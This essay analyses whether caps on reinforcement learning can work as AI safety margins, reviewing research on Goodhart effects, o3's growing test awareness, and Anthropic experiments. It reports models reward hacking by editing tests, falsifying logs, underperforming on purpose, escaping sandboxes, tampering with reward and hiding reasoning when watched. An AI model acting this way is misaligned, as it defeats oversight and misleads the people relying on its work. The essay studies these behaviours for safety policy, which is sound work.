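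### Stopping while improvement is still guaranteed

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a rule for RL itself. They describe a model's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, so every possible behaviour is a point in a space with flat walls. Any reward corresponds to a direction in that space. The reward the developer measures and the one they intended point in somewhat different directions, and the angle between them shows how wrong the measured reward is.

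A walker wants to go north, but a faulty compass sends them north-east, 45 degrees off. In an open field, every step still takes them further north. Then they reach a wall running east-south-east. They follow it because each step still makes some progress towards the north-east, but they are now drifting south. Training does the same when it has used up the easy improvements and can raise the measured reward only by lowering the intended one.

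Progress slows before this happens, which serves as a warning. The walker moved one metre north-east for every metre walked in the open field, but moves only 0.38 metres north-east for every metre walked along the wall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that training can't reduce the intended reward as long as the measured reward rises, for each unit of change in behaviour, by at least sin θ times the fastest possible rate, where θ is the largest angle that the developer believes could separate the two rewards. If θ is 45 degrees, sin θ is 0.71. The walker's rate along the wall is below this threshold, so it should stop at the wall.

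The rule depends entirely on θ. If the walker wrongly believed that the compass was off by at most 20 degrees, the limit would be 0.34, so a rate of 0.38 would look acceptable and they would walk south. Karwowski and colleagues accept that if the angle is too small, their rule may in the worst case do no better than unrestricted training. An angle that is too large is safe but ends training earlier than necessary.

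The researchers tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids, random networks and branching trees, with many pairs of measured and intended rewards. Without the rule, more training eventually reduced the intended reward in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and the rule prevented this every time. But stopping early also gave up real improvements, with an average loss of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type of world. A company would probably find that loss hard to accept for ordinary products, though it might be reasonable for a training run that could do serious damage.

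This rule is a kind of safety margin. It keeps the developer away from the point where improvement stops being certain, at a distance that depends on how much the developer knows about the grader. If careful checks reduced θ from 45 to 20 degrees, the minimum rate would fall from 0.71 to 0.34 and training could continue for longer. Under a fixed cap on steps or KL divergence, the same checks would not allow any more training.

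It is doubtful that anyone can estimate θ for a leading company's graders. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of data behind the grader, or by having experts judge a sample of behaviour. Their method also requires measuring how often the model takes each action in each situation, which is possible on a small grid but would be expensive and noisy for a language model working at a computer.

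Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic. They argue that training never fully achieves the objective that developers specify, and that developers can never fully specify what they want. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, nobody can tell beforehand how much optimisation will turn a useful system into a harmful one. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. This is a good argument for having some limit, but it makes the limit harder to set, because a regulator who doesn't know where the danger begins can't tell whether a given cap is below that point.

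### When a small drift hides a large failure

A more basic problem with KL limits is that a model can get an excellent average score with almost no KL divergence and almost no improvement in the true value of its attempts. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for cases where the measured reward is the sum of true value and an error, and the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are rare but not extremely rare.

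Suppose a developer trains a model to run a simulated online shop and rewards it for recorded profit. A bug occasionally records very large profits, and the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion attempts and average 1,500. If the model learns to use the bug to score above 1,000 in 1% of its attempts and behaves as before in the rest, its average score rises by about 15. The divergence is roughly the new probability multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which it has grown: 0.01 × ln(10,000,000), or 0.16 nats. Accounting for the other attempts reduces this to 0.15.

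By aiming for even larger errors, the model can get the same average score with less drift.

| Scores the model aims for | Original chance | New chance | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Above 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |
| Above 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 15 | 0.00003 |

In the last row, the shop works no better than before in 999,999 attempts out of a million. Any KL limit above zero would allow some version of this.

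The trick works because, as the errors get larger, the model needs to trigger the bug much less often, while the logarithm of the factor by which the bug's probability has to grow increases only slowly. It fails with thinner tails. If the chance of a score above t were e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm would grow in proportion to t and offset the drop in how often the bug is triggered, so the divergence would stay near 15 nats however large the errors were. With a bell curve, the divergence would keep rising.

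Kwa and colleagues checked two openly available reward models and found scores mostly consistent with thin tails. They also searched for nonsense text that would score very highly. Inserting the best text they found into 1% of answers would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so it would have been a very inefficient way to exploit the reward model. They couldn't search every possible text, and they point out that heavy tails are common in real-world data such as financial returns.

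The proof also shows only that such a model exists. Whether RL would find it depends on how training goes, and a model can hardly learn from an event that happens once in 10²¹ attempts, so the first row is more worrying than the last. But a capable model might work out from the code that the bug exists, without first triggering it by chance.

Capping the score prevents this failure. A pass-or-fail grader never gives more than 1, so no single attempt can raise the average much. But ordinary reward hacking is still possible. A model that edited the test in 1% of attempts before training and in every attempt afterwards has moved by at least 4.6 nats. It gets a perfect score without fixing anything. A limit on the score can also distort the task. A trading system that gets the same penalty for losing a thousand pounds as for losing a billion has no incentive to avoid the larger loss.

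Thin-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are thin-tailed and unrelated to true value, relaxing the KL penalty enough makes the true value as high as one likes. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true value fall in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there were related to quality, so that the features that inflated the grader's scores also made the answers worse. If so, a company would have to study what its grader gets wrong as well as how often.

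### What an inspector could use

KL divergence would work best as an alarm within one company. If a developer uses the same method from run to run, a sudden rise in drift from a fixed starting model is a good reason to look more closely. KL divergence would be a poor basis for a common legal limit, because the same value means different things for different methods, and a small value doesn't rule out a serious failure. The total information from the grader could support a limit on episodes, and it is easy to calculate from pass rates.

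The most useful check is probably to compare the training score with a separate measure that isn't used in training. Gao and colleagues found that RL and best-of-n looked much more alike when they plotted the gold reward against the score the model was optimising rather than against KL divergence. A company doesn't have a gold reward, but it can ask people to review a sample of attempts. Suppose the checkout model's pass rate rises from 60% to 80% while reviewers find that the share of real fixes stays at 55%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 25, and almost all of the apparent progress is false. With 400 randomly chosen attempts, the reviewers' figure would be accurate to within about 5 points.

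An inspector could require the company to state in advance how large a gap should pause the run. This would apply the idea behind the early-stopping rule without requiring anyone to measure an angle, and like that rule, it would let a developer with a better grader train for longer. But it would not come with a proof. Reviewers may miss a clever hack, and if the company keeps adjusting its training until they approve, it is optimising against their opinion too.

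Heavy tails would be easier to catch. In the shop example, 1% of attempts produced nearly all of the improvement. An inspector could ask for the share of the total reward from the top 1% of attempts, and have someone read those attempts. A hack the model uses once in a million attempts could still escape notice if the company kept only a sample of its records.

Researchers are also looking for signs of change inside the model. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses the local learning coefficient, which measures a solution's complexity by how precisely the parameters must be set for it to work. The researchers trained an agent to find cheese on a grid where the cheese was often in the top-left corner. At first the agent moved up and left at random, then it learned to head for that corner, and finally it went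 straight to the cheese wherever it was. The coefficient rose sharply at each change. Inspectors might one day use such jumps to decide when to retest a model mid-training. But the jumps in this experiment accompanied better behaviour, so a rise shows that something has changed without showing that it has gone wrong.

These measures concern the gap between what a developer rewards and what the developer wants. A model trained with a perfect grader to break into computers could pass them all and still be extremely dangerous if misused. A regulator would have to test for that ability separately, however little optimisation pressure it took to produce.

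## Whether danger grows with the amount of reinforcement learning

More RL usually makes a model more capable, and greater capability can be dangerous whatever the model's inclinations. People disagree more about whether additional RL also makes a model more likely to cheat, deceive people or ignore restrictions. If it does, a cap on RL would help even a developer with excellent training tasks. If bad behaviour comes mainly from bad tasks, a company could stay well below the cap and still produce a more dangerous model than a company that used more RL on better tasks.

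Evidence on whether danger grows with the amount of reinforcement learning is scarce because companies began looking only recently. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues explain in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that the Claude 4 models were the first whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. Anthropic found several problems, including a willingness to take harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas.

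### Awareness of being tested

The best evidence that the amount of reinforcement learning matters comes from OpenAI's o3. In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the same tests to checkpoints of o3, which are copies of the model saved during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) extended this analysis in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's alignment blog.

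During part of the RL meant to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training, the model wrote more often that it might be in an alignment test. On such tests, the share of attempts in which it wrote this rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this stage of training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on difficult engineering tasks, so the model hadn't just learned to mention alignment tests everywhere.

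Test awareness can make test results misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it suspects nothing and 2% of the time when it recognises a test. If more RL raised the share of tests it recognises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured misbehaviour rate would fall from 9.8% to 8.4%. The model would look safer, although neither underlying rate had changed.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked a broader behavior they call metagaming, in which the model reasons about scoring or supervision that the scenario doesn't mention. On one impossible programming task, o3's reasoning addressed whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer. Metagaming became more common on both the alignment tests and the engineering tasks.

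Two comparisons make the result more convincing. In a test where the model was pressured to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so the model wasn't mentioning graders more often just because it was writing more. In another test, the model's awareness of being tested rose considerably over training when it learned that a high score would stop its developers from releasing it, but not when a low score would stop the release.

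The evidence on the model's actions is less clear. In one test, o3 answers a private survey about its wish for more power and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. As training continued, o3 reasoned increasingly about oversight, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start. In many of the other alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed similarly high.

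o3 rarely succeeded at reward hacking during this part of its training, which casts doubt on the hope of solving the problem by repairing tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that thinking about how an attempt will be scored generally helps a model score well, so heavy RL on a capable model might favour such thinking even when reward hacking rarely succeeds. If they are right, even flawless tasks would produce some test awareness, and limiting the amount of RL would address a problem that better tasks can't.

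But o3 became more capable over the same period, and a more capable model might recognise tests more often however its developers had trained it. Metagaming also increased in later RL runs at OpenAI, so the increase is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Those runs still don't separate the effect of RL from the effect of ability.

### What later training changed

OpenAI trained o3 further before releasing it, partly to improve its alignment. The table compares a checkpoint from late in the capabilities training with the released model.

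| Test | Metagaming, late in RL | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, late in RL | Misaligned actions, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Scoring badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |

Further training nearly eliminated falsified logs but made deliberate underperformance about six times as common. An inspector who knew only how much RL o3 had received could not have predicted either result. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model now keeps honest logs for good reasons or has merely stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

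Given these results, a low ceiling on all post-training compute is risky, because alignment training counts toward it too. A company that reached the ceiling after its capabilities training might have to release a model like the late checkpoint, which falsified the log 95% of the time.

### How cheating spreads to other behaviour

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) is evidence that the kind of training can matter more than the amount. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL in real environments where they knew cheating would work. At around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse in unrelated situations. It pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage safety research. After RLHF, the model behaved well in some settings but still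 badly in others, so a company would have to test every setting in which it planned to use the model.

When the researchers then told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack but showed much less of the other misbehaviour.

The checkout example from the opening section suggests why. In one run, the model is instructed to make a proper repair but edits the test file instead. The update makes that edit more likely when the model's instructions show that its developers wouldn't want it, so it trains the model to ignore their wishes. In a second run, the instructions allow any change that makes the test pass. The model makes the same edit and gets the same score, but this update trains it to follow instructions. A log of compute, episodes and scores would look almost the same for both runs.

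One argument for a ceiling is that stopping earlier would probably have prevented the wider misbehaviour in this experiment, which appeared only once the model had learned to cheat. But the stopping point depends on how easy the cheat is to find, and the researchers had made it easy by describing cheats beforehand. A ceiling low enough to prevent cheating in that run would also stop a great deal of harmless training elsewhere. Giving the model permission to cheat has a drawback too, because the developer still ends up with a model that has practised cheating, while customers want one that fixes their discount bug.

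In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments taken from the company's real training runs. Models had already cheated in some of these environments, and reviewers had found that cheating was possible in the rest. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked the systems of fictional third parties and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving wouldn't earn a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought rewards beyond the current task.

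Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model behaved worse in the cybersecurity simulations after RL on the 80 flawed environments than before it, and worse than several of the company's public models. The public models had presumably received far more RL than 80 environments could provide, so their better behavior is evidence against the idea that danger simply rises with the amount of RL. The experiment did not include a copy trained for equally long on repaired versions of the same environments, so some of the change might be due to the extra training rather than the flaws. The flaws are a much more likely cause, however, because the model was fixated on graders.

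### More training with the same flaws

The effect of more RL depends on the quality of the environments. If a tenth of the episodes in a run take place in flawed environments, a million episodes include 100,000 chances to learn from a flaw. Halving the run reduces this to 50,000, while repairing nine-tenths of the flaws and keeping the run at full length reduces it to 10,000. So danger could well rise with the amount of RL if the mix of tasks stays the same, but a developer could still reduce it more by improving the mix. The calculation is only a rough guide, because a better model will find flaws that a weaker one missed, and Kaplan has warned that a mistake in even one environment can do damage.

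A good argument for limiting the quantity of RL is that checking tasks takes people and time. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could vet them. Automated reviews flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to make each decision, and reward hacks and misconfigurations began to arrive faster than staff could deal with them. If a company can check 100 new environments a week but adds 300, two-thirds go into training unchecked. Adding more RL then makes the training worse, even though RL itself hasn't changed. A limit based on the number of environments a company can review would fit this problem better than a limit on FLOP.

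In February, Anthropic dealt with a smaller problem in the RL run for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one, and was collecting a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. This temporarily reduced the amount of RL, but the run continued, and the lasting change was to the tasks.

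More RL can also reduce a problem. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests, and looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. Claude Mythos 5, for example, kept insisting that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records of RL runs, but it didn't become more common as the runs went on. Adding more alignment environments to RL made it less common on a test that Anthropic kept out of training.

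Newer models also did better in a simulated version of one incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause of the original behaviour, and it doesn't know how well the simulation's results carry over to the real internet. Still, if danger rose steadily with capability and training, Mythos 5.1 shouldn't have done better than Mythos 5.

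### Whether models become harder to monitor

RL might also do harm by making a model's reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that RL at the scale of its leading models hadn't materially reduced monitorability. It has since released much of its test suite for other developers to use, and has included results in its safety reports for several models, from o3 to GPT-5.4.

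Comparing released models can show whether monitorability is falling over time, but it can't isolate the effect of RL, because the models may also differ in base model, tasks and safety training. Comparing checkpoints from a single training run isolates that effect better. OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before release.

OpenAI accidentally came close to running an experiment when AI graders could see the written reasoning in some of the RL for its recent models, which it tries to prevent. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake hadn't damaged monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined that evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

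The o3 results are less comforting because, over that run, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to supervision outside the scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual reading to notice this. Someone looking for misbehaviour could still have read all of the reasoning, but would have had to learn the new meanings of some words. A small loss of this kind may not show up in an overall monitorability score.

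### Why behaviour can change suddenly

Even if more RL makes a model more dangerous, the danger may not grow in proportion to the amount of RL. For example, suppose the checkout model edits the test file in one attempt out of 10,000 when RL begins, and the odds of an edit double every 100 steps because each edit earns a high score.

| Steps of RL | Attempts in which the model edits the test |
|---|---|
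| 0 | 0.01% |
| 600 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,500 | 77% |
| 3,000 | more than 99.9% |

The first 600 steps seem to have no effect. Between steps 1,000 and 1,500, an occasional fault becomes the model's usual method, and the last 1,500 steps add less than a quarter to the total. A limit of 600 steps would be very effective here, while lowering a limit from 3,000 to 2,000 would accomplish almost nothing.

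When the jump comes depends on how often the model cheats at the start. If the starting rate were one in a million, the jump would come about 660 steps later. Even at the original, higher rate, a tester who read 400 attempts before training began would have only a 4% chance of seeing any cheating, so nobody could calculate a safe ceiling on training from such a test.

Elliott and colleagues, whose cheese-finding agent learned in sudden stages, offer a deeper reason for expecting jumps. They study an idealised learner that gives every possible setting of the model's parameters a probability and revises those probabilities as it sees more episodes. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner favours whichever kind of solution has the lowest value of

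n × regret + λ × ln n

n is the number of episodes, and regret is how far the solution's average reward falls short of the best possible. λ, the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. The first term grows faster than the second, so reward matters more as n increases. The learner therefore starts with a simple solution that does fairly well and later switches to a more complex one that does better.

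The switch can be sharp. In a hypothetical example, a simple solution has a regret of 0.10 and a complexity of 10, and a complex one has a regret of 0.05 and a complexity of 40. The two are level at about 5,125 episodes. At 5,000 episodes the learner favours the simple solution by about 250 to 1, and at 5,250 it favours the complex one by about the same ratio. An observer would see little change between 1,000 and 5,000 episodes, then an almost complete switch after 5% more training.

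The cheese-finding experiment fits this pattern, but it didn't involve a language model or misbehaviour. Real training also adjusts one set of parameters at a time instead of weighing all possible sets. The theory gives no reason to think the later stages are the dangerous ones. Editing a test file is simpler than repairing a bug and better rewarded, so a learner that finds this trick might adopt it early and keep it.

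For a regulator, the possibility of sudden change is a reason to have models tested often during a training run. A developer who tests every 1,000 steps could find a model almost unchanged in one test and thoroughly corrupted in the next. Sudden change is also a reason to keep old checkpoints. Anthropic could undo three days of training only because it had saved a copy of the model from before that period.

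### Restricting kinds of reinforcement learning

If tasks matter this much, a rule could restrict the kinds of RL a company does without limiting the total amount. In the summer of 2026, after its models had broken into outside systems, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models. During the pause, which lasted several weeks, it built a classifier that recognises attempts to probe or escape an environment, and designed it so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading the classifier. By the end of August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

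In April, before those incidents came to light, Anthropic had gone further to improve the quality of its tasks by halting changes to its production RL environments for about a month while engineers rebuilt the software behind them. Every environment and reward must now follow an agreed specification. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and Anthropic returned each one to use only after it was fixed.

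Checking at this scale needs automation, and OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases call for AI agents to find and repair flawed environments. But Anthropic found that some of its human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It has begun tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A repair agent is also an AI model and may share the blind spots of the model in training.

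A simpler restriction is to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning. Both companies support this rule, but both have broken it by accident. Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the model's reasoning. An inspector could check compliance by looking at what the grading software receives, without judging anyone's intentions or estimating any risk. The rule is as clear as a ceiling on compute, and it restricts something developers already consider harmful.

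A rule against flawed environments is harder to enforce, but an inspector could pick 100 environments at random and have experts try to cheat in them. If 10% of the company's environments were flawed and the experts always found the flaw, the chance of picking no flawed ones would be less than one in 30,000. If 1% were flawed, that chance would be 37%, and the inspector would need about 300 environments to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. So an inspector could reliably detect the level of problems that Anthropic found in April, but would need much larger samples to distinguish between companies with low rates of flaws.

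Companies would also argue over which environments count as "higher-risk." The term could cover only environments that teach hacking, or any environment with access to real tools, and a company that wanted to continue training would prefer the narrower definition. Even a good definition wouldn't prevent the test awareness that o3 developed while succeeding at very little reward hacking. Restricting the kinds of RL addresses reward hacking, the better-understood danger, but limiting the amount of RL might still be worthwhile because of test awareness.

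### An experiment that could settle it

The most useful experiment would be to train copies of one base model on the same tasks for different lengths of time, then train more copies for the same length of time on different tasks.

Researchers could prepare four sets of tasks. Reviewers would repair the first as thoroughly as they could. The second would be identical except for known flaws in 1% of the tasks, and the third would have flaws in 10%. The fourth would contain the same flaws as the third, but the instructions would say that shortcuts were acceptable. The researchers would train a copy of the model on each set and save checkpoints after one, two, four and eight units of RL. Because sudden changes may happen at different times by chance, they would run the experiment three times.

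That makes twelve runs. If each used as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, the total would be 1.2 million, a little more than the Allen Institute used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. A leading company could easily afford this, but it would have to isolate the copies carefully, since some would probably turn out like the model that Anthropic trained on 80 bad environments.

Researchers would then run the same tests of honesty, willingness to cause harm, monitorability and ability on each checkpoint. Models may act differently when they recognize a test, so many of the tests should come from records of ordinary work. The people who judge the results shouldn't know which checkpoint produced them. Researchers could also test a stronger base model with less RL. If it matched the original model's ability but behaved better, RL would be a more likely cause of the original's worse behavior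 than ability, though the difference between the base models could also be responsible.

If misbehaviour rose with training even on the repaired tasks, supporters of a ceiling would have the evidence they currently lack. If it rose only on the flawed tasks, restricting those tasks would be a better policy than a ceiling. The fourth set would then show how much of the harm came from the instructions. If the repeated runs deteriorated at very different points, no single ceiling would be reliable, and regulators would do better to require frequent tests.

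OpenAI could provide a small part of the answer much sooner by publishing how much compute o3's training used between the checkpoint that recognised 2% of alignment tests and the one that recognised 20.6%, along with the results for every checkpoint in between.

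## Whether safety margins can be measured and enforced

Conventions for counting RL compute differ by a factor of about two, and the two estimates for DeepSeek's R1-Zero run differ by a factor of about five. Estimates of what a model can do may differ by a factor of more than twenty. In June 2026 METR published an estimate of 11.3 hours for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Other ways of scoring the model's cheating gave 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

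### How wrong a capability test can be

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a 16-hour programming task. It solves the task honestly in four, fails in three, and in the other three gets a passing score by tampering with the scoring program. If tampering counts as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time and its horizon is below 16 hours. If the evaluators leave those attempts out, it succeeds in four of seven, or 57%, and its horizon is above 16 hours. If tampering counts as success, the rate is 70%.

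Each choice is defensible. A model that tampers hasn't shown that it can write the program, but it might have managed if it had tried. Tampering is also a dangerous skill in itself if the concern is that a model could get past its safeguards. RL makes the choice matter more, because a run that teaches a model to cheat produces more of these ambiguous attempts.

A cautious company would size its buffer from the top of METR's interval, which is 3.5 times the estimate. Under the schedule used earlier to size margins, ability also grows 2.4-fold before new safeguards are ready, so the total buffer is a factor of about 8.4. If a model's estimated limit is 11.3-hour jobs, its safeguards would have to withstand a model that can do 95-hour jobs.

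| Highest plausible horizon | Multiple of METR's estimate | Buffer, with 2.4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| 71 hours | 6.3 | 15 |
| 270 hours | 24 | 57 |

If ability doubles every four months, an eightfold buffer means preparing about a year ahead, and a 57-fold buffer almost two years. Few companies would accept the larger buffer without objecting, so they could care more about the rule for scoring cheats than about the size of the margin written into law. These buffers are also correct only if the company knows exactly what its safeguards can withstand. If it overrates them by a factor of two, the smallest buffer in the table rises to 17-fold.

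Some of the error would be fairly easy to reduce. If the interval is wide mainly because the test has too few long tasks, using four times as many would roughly halve the interval's width on a logarithmic scale. The upper bound would then be 1.9 times the estimate, and a buffer of 4.5 would be enough. More tasks wouldn't settle how to score cheating, though.

They also wouldn't help much with a model that recognises tests. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. It also reports that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

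If a model behaves well in 300 tests, evaluators can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 1% of the time in situations like those. If it behaved well in 150 of them only because it recognised them as tests, evaluators can conclude from the other 150 only that the rate is below 2%. This weaker bound would be tolerable if the recognised tests were a random half, but they may well be the most important ones, because it is hard to fake a convincing chance to take over a data centre. If the model recognised every test of that kind, the evaluators have learned nothing about what it would do with a real chance.

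A test can also miss some of a model's abilities, for instance when the model underperforms on purpose, perhaps because its developer trained it to. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and by having AI reviewers search the company's research records for signs that it trained the model to underperform. A short round of training should bring back an ability the model was hiding, whereas an ability it lacked would take much longer to build.

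Abilities that no one has brought out yet are harder to measure. DeepSeek's base model scored several times higher on a mathematics competition after RL, so testing only the base model would have badly underestimated what it could do with more training. This matters if thieves might steal the parameters and do the RL themselves. An auditor would need a rule for how much extra training a test should include, and a company would prefer less. Nearly all of these errors make the model look weaker than it is, so a margin based on the middle of the range of estimates would usually be too small.

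### Promises that a company can revise

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that if a careful company pauses while its rivals are level with it, they will carry on, and the most advanced models will then come from companies that took fewer precautions.

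Amodei made a broader version of this argument in November. He thinks Anthropic can do more to improve the rest of the industry's safety practices when it is ahead, though he admits being ahead also speeds up the field. He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

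Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can be, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Tech Trenches dismisses a separate pledge from June, to slow down only if every rival did too, as one Anthropic would never have to keep.

The critics have the better argument about the February change. A pledge that lapses when a rival catches up will lapse when the race is closest and companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners. A company can still sensibly carry on in those circumstances, but outsiders can no longer treat the pledge as a safety margin.

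OpenAI's policy has a similar exception. As 80,000 Hours describes it, the 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. When several companies have clauses like this, the company with the weakest rules can set the standard for all of them. If each of five companies independently had a 10% chance of relaxing its rules in a given year, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did, and the others could then follow. According to InfoCom, Amodei thinks that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

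A voluntary compute ceiling would be just as easy to abandon, so this history is evidence against voluntary rules more than against margins. But a company can weaken a margin without announcing it. If the company decides that its tests are accurate to within a factor of 2 instead of 3.5, its buffer falls from 8.4 to 4.8 while the written policy stays the same. To loosen a ceiling by as much, it would have to raise the written limit.

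The law can make even a voluntary promise more credible. Tech Trenches complains that nobody can verify Anthropic's delay of a pretraining run because nobody outside the company saw the original date. But Anthropic had also told investors in October, before its shares began trading, that it had put off a pretraining run by more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something.

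### Compute rules and risk assessments compared

The AI Futures Project published the fullest comparison of compute rules and risk assessments in August. It found compute rules fairer and easier to audit, but most of the delay they create comes while models are still fairly weak. Risk assessments slow companies down when the danger is greatest, but they rely on judgements that companies, or a hostile government, would try to influence.

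The August proposal would average several assessors' estimates, so the result can depend on who chooses the weights. Suppose the limit is 1%, and one assessor puts a company's monthly risk of catastrophe at 0.3% while another puts it at 3%. With equal weights, the average is 1.65% and the company has to stop. If the regulator gives the first assessor 80% of the weight, the average is 0.84% and the company may continue. AI Futures would use the same weights for every company, which prevents open favouritism, but someone still has to choose them, whereas an auditor adding up GPU-hours has no comparable choice to make.

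By 30 November the group had become more sceptical of risk assessments. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against a regime in which a company may deploy a model only after convincing outside auditors that it is safe. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work less well than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is.

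This criticism is fair for a safety case without a margin, but a properly sized margin works like a braking distance. The eightfold buffer above includes the months a company needs to notice the danger and respond. Westover's analogy does show that the assumed response time has to be realistic. If new safeguards took six months instead of two, the buffer would roughly double, to 17-fold.

His second objection is harder to answer. He says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue. A company could then do dangerous work with official approval. Setting a safety margin requires estimating how much strain a model will put on its safeguards and how much they can withstand. Engineers can estimate the strain only poorly,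 and they can hardly estimate what the safeguards will withstand if the model might find ways around them.

Westover also points out dangers that exist before any deployment, such as thieves stealing a discovery from a company that hasn't yet built a dangerous model. And if every deployment needs approval, companies have less reason to release models or try them on tasks where they might misbehave, so the public could become less aware of what AI can do. He admits that assessors might also hold a company back for so long that a hostile country overtakes it.

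He targets a rule on deployment, which is narrower than some real proposals. Amodei would let the government block training and internal use as well as releases, and OpenAI's safety cases apply to RL runs before anyone deploys the model. These proposals would catch more, but the assessments would be no less subjective.

### What an auditor would inspect

Under a compute rule, an auditor would mostly read logs. Larsen and Dean propose recording each job's GPU-hours, along with details such as who ran it and which chips and model it used. Staff would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and then AI and human reviewers would classify each job. Any job that improved capabilities would count as capabilities work, even if it also improved safety. This would settle many disputes over classification in advance, although Larsen and Dean concede that edge cases remain.

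An auditor could first check that a company's records account for all of its chip time. A company with 100,000 chips has about 73 million GPU-hours in a month. If its logged jobs and idle chips account for only 70 million, the missing 3 million would be enough for thirty runs the size of R1-Zero's. A company could also hide work by logging it as idle time, which would be plausible because every company has spare machines and new racks waiting to start. Electricity records would help expose this, because a busy chip uses far more power than an idle one.

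Finding RL among the logged jobs is harder because generating attempts looks very similar to serving customers. The network traffic differs, however, because in RL the training chips send new parameters to the generating chips with every update, while a model that serves customers may keep the same parameters for weeks. For a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each, every update is 64 gigabytes. A device that records network traffic could detect this pattern, but AI Futures warns that such devices could expose customers' data if auditors used them carelessly.

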